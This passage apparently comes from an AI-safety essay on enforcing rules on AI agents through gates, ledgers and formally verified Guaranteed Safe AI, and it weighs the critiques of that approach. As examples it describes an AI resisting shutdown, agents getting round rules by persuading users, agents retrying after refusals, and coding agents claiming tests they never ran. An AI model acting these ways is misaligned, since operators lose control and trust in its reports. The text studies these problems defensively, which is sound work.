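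The assumption may already be too optimistic. An agent can try another approach after a refusal without a lasting model of itself, and in Ray's experiment some attacks succeeded only when a gate was on.

Enforcing an exact rule with a complete record doesn't depend on this assumption. Ray's definition of soundness covers every sequence of actions an agent could propose, including those a brilliant planner would choose. For example, if a gate limits total payments to $500 and adds them up correctly, no choice of payments can exceed the limit.

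With this guarantee, the operator doesn't have to trust the agent's aims, but only if the gate covers every payment route and the ledger is correct. A more capable system threatens the guarantee because it may be more likely to notice a route that bypasses the gate or transactions that the ledger misses.

Rules with scores and thresholds are much weaker. If a judge rates ten disclosures separately and each falls just below the threshold, the gate allows all ten, whatever they reveal together. A running total solves this when there is a formula for computing it, as there is for the privacy budget, but most questions of meaning have no such formula. Kaptein and colleagues suggest that the engine simulate how the agent might continue and score the whole projected path. This would require predicting the agent's behavior, probably with another model, and they leave open whether that can be reliable.

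Hong and colleagues suggest that explaining refusals to an agent helps it complete its task properly, but an explanation also helps an agent with a bad aim understand the rules better.

### When the harm is in what people are persuaded to do

Near the end of Yudkowsky's story, the programmers have ruled out all involuntary drugging, so the AI plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin. People would then harm themselves, and no rule about the AI's own drug purchases would apply.

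A payments assistant could do something similar by convincing its user that Dana is owed $5,000 when she isn't. P2 limits what the assistant can send her, but the user can open a banking app and make the transfer. The assistant never breaks P2, but the user still loses the money. The company could apply the cap to the user's own transfers too. The assistant could then persuade someone to raise the cap, so the company might require a second person's consent and a day's delay for any increase.

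"Does not manipulate" can't be written as an exact rule. Whether a sentence manipulates someone depends on whether it is true, what it leaves out and what the listener already believes. Dickson (2024) makes a similar point about misinformation in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. The recipient of a chatbot's answer might post it on social media, use it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so it isn't clear whose mind a checker would need to model. Even a genuine photograph can mislead when presented out of context. A judge can catch crude cases, though it will make some errors, and no counter or database lookup can replace it.

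A gate can work better if it leaves the system little room to persuade anyone. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes checking both that an answer is correct and that no other answer would be. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. This would suit a request to total five invoices, but it is useless for an assistant that people want to talk things over with.

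### Avoiding the conflict altogether

If rules can't cover everything, it seems better to build a system that doesn't look for ways around them. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* proposes a design rule that the people running an advanced AI should never come into conflict with it. If the AI has an off-switch, the designers should first make the AI want the switch to exist, and then work on guarding it. A system that searches for an escape route is a failed design even if it doesn't find one, because it might have found one that nobody thought of.

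The principle allows outside barriers as a fallback. A nuclear power plant has a containment shell even though its operators don't plan on a meltdown. Similarly, Arbital recommends keeping an AI under development off the internet even if its designers believe it wouldn't misuse the connection.

Nobody yet has a reliable way to follow the principle, and Arbital calls implementing it "a major open problem". For example, an AI that wants to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent its shutdown, since it can't fetch coffee while it is off. If the designers make it want an off-switch to exist, it may still want nobody to press the switch. If they also make it obey whenever people want to press the switch, it has a reason to influence what people want. An operator therefore can't simply choose good aims instead of outside enforcement.

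The comparison with a containment shell also doesn't fit rules like P2. A well-meaning assistant that doesn't know about this morning's payment will sometimes propose another that breaks the cap. The gate's refusal doesn't mean the assistant's aims are bad. Perfect aims can't replace the missing record, as the two-histories argument shows, so enforcing such rules routinely requires the gate, even with a perfectly loyal agent.

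### Guaranteed safe AI

The gates described so far check an agent's actions against rules. The most ambitious reply to the objection is to check the consequences too. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose doing this with three components:

- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
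- A *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The AI can remain a black box. If the proof covers every consequence that matters, the AI's aims make no difference.

The gate for P2 is a very small example of this design and helps show where the difficulty lies. The second column below adapts an example by Dalrymple and colleagues, and the third adapts their discussion of chatbots.

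| | Spending cap | Self-driving car | "Never give harmful advice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | The ledger, a clock and the routes by which money can leave | Roads, weather, other drivers and the car's own parts | What any user might do with the advice, and what would follow |
| Specification | The day's total stays under the cap | Traffic and safety rules in order of priority | A definition of harm |
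| Verifier | One addition and one comparison | A proof or a limit on the probability of a violation | Unclear until the other two exist |

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect to one proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to an account of everything people might want in every situation. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to check.

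They argue for proof over testing because testers can miss serious failures. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways past its safety measures within a day of its release. They use bridges as their example of what better theory can achieve. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the forces involved.

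### Whether the world model can carry the burden

Critics reply that the hard part is now in the world model and the specification. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says "you've just moved [the problem] around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather developers list the threats directly and explain why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

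Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software was free of certain faults, but this proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%. Biology is even harder. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

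*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model doesn't have to be exact. "The temperature stays below 50 degrees" can be true and useful even if nobody can predict the temperature. Similarly, to show that a virus can't infect people, it may be enough to prove that none of its proteins could let it enter a human cell, without simulating a body. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, so in Ray's terms it would be sound but not transparent.

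That is a good answer where a simple, cautious limit exists. But Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that an easily measured proxy may stop matching real harm once a capable AI optimises for the proxy. This is the nearest unblocked strategy problem again, with a specification in place of a list of penalties. A proof that an AI meets an incomplete specification does not protect against harms the specification leaves out.

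A proof rules out errors in its reasoning but not in its assumptions, so small errors in the world model also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. With ε at 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37%, the same as for a trained model that complies 99.9% of the time.

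Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the world model's predictions with what happens and switching to a simpler backup system when they disagree. The backup has to suit the task, since turning off the controller of a moving car isn't safe. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes one such design, which checks only that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next few steps. Like the shields that Könighofer and colleagues survey, this design doesn't have to predict the whole future.

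Progress since 2024 has helped most with the verifier. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* reports that success on one test of automated theorem proving rose from 26% to 63% in a year, and AI systems have become much better at proving theorems since. But Dickson argued that proving was never the main obstacle. Better proving doesn't fix a weakness in Agent-C, whose proof still holds when the agent has wrongly recorded a customer's consent.

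Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI don't claim that it can replace good aims everywhere. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* says that the approach doesn't try to change an AI's goals and isn't promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what individual people do. It suits systems that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains. Some smaller applications could come sooner, including machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. These would enforce exact rules, much as gates already do.

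### Safety as a property of the whole system

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI safety is not a property of a model. Their main concern is misuse. A fraudster and an honest company may ask a model for the same polite email about an unpaid bill, and the link or account number that the fraudster adds later makes that email fraudulent. The model can't help one and refuse the other when their requests are identical, so Narayanan and Kapoor think that most defences belong outside the model, for example in the software that scans incoming email.

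This applies the two-histories argument to users, and it doesn't show that the model's aims are irrelevant. A model that harms people without anyone asking it to may do so in many deployments, and its developer has good reason to call that behavior a property of the model.

The Next Web's 2026 opinion article *Aligning the model was never going to govern it* distinguishes alignment, which concerns how a model tends to behave, from governance, which concerns who used it, on what data and under whose policy. Even a perfectly aligned model can't give an auditor a record of those facts. The article says that alignment is still necessary and that a control layer makes the surrounding system accountable but doesn't make the model safe.

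Some researchers went further in 2026 and argued that "safe" should describe a trace together with evidence that someone can check. A gate could then block unsupported claims of success as well as dangerous actions. For instance, it could reject a coding agent's work unless it includes test results, which would stop the agent from claiming to have run tests it never ran. But software can pass its tests and still work badly, so an agent that aims only to pass them may still deliver poor work.

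### False confidence

Arbital warns against the attitude that a meltdown doesn't matter because there is a containment shell. A visible gate could encourage the same attitude. Operators might then give the agent more access, and developers might put less effort into training. There seems to be no study that measures either effect. Such a study would have to compare similar companies with and without gates on how much access they give their agents and how much they spend on training.

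There is evidence that a gate can hide a bad agent. In the procurement experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the dummy policy, a program with no judgment, did about as well behind the gate as Qwen3-235B, so no one could tell the two apart by these results alone. The difference would matter as soon as the gate failed or the agent faced a decision that no rule covered.

The studies of approval prompts are weaker evidence. People approved dangerous commands or turned the prompts off, but fatigue explains this at least as well as trust in a safety mechanism does.

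False confidence can also increase the possible loss. If a year without incidents persuades a company to raise the cap from $500 to $50,000, the gate will enforce the new cap just as reliably, but an agent with a bad aim can cost the company a hundred times as much.

A gate doesn't have to weaken the incentive to train well, because its log records what the agent tried to do. Hong and colleagues used records of this kind to show that GPT-5 attempted violations in fewer airline runs than GPT-4o. If an agent proposes a payment without knowing the day's total, the attempt is not evidence about its aims, but if it keeps proposing the payment after reading the total, it has at least ignored the rule.

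Developers should be cautious about training a model directly to avoid the gate's refusals, since it might learn what the gate catches rather than what the rule is for. Keeping some checks out of training and using them only to measure the model would help reveal this. Operators can track how often an agent attempts a violation separately from how often it succeeds. If they track only successful violations, a perfect gate will make every model look equally safe.
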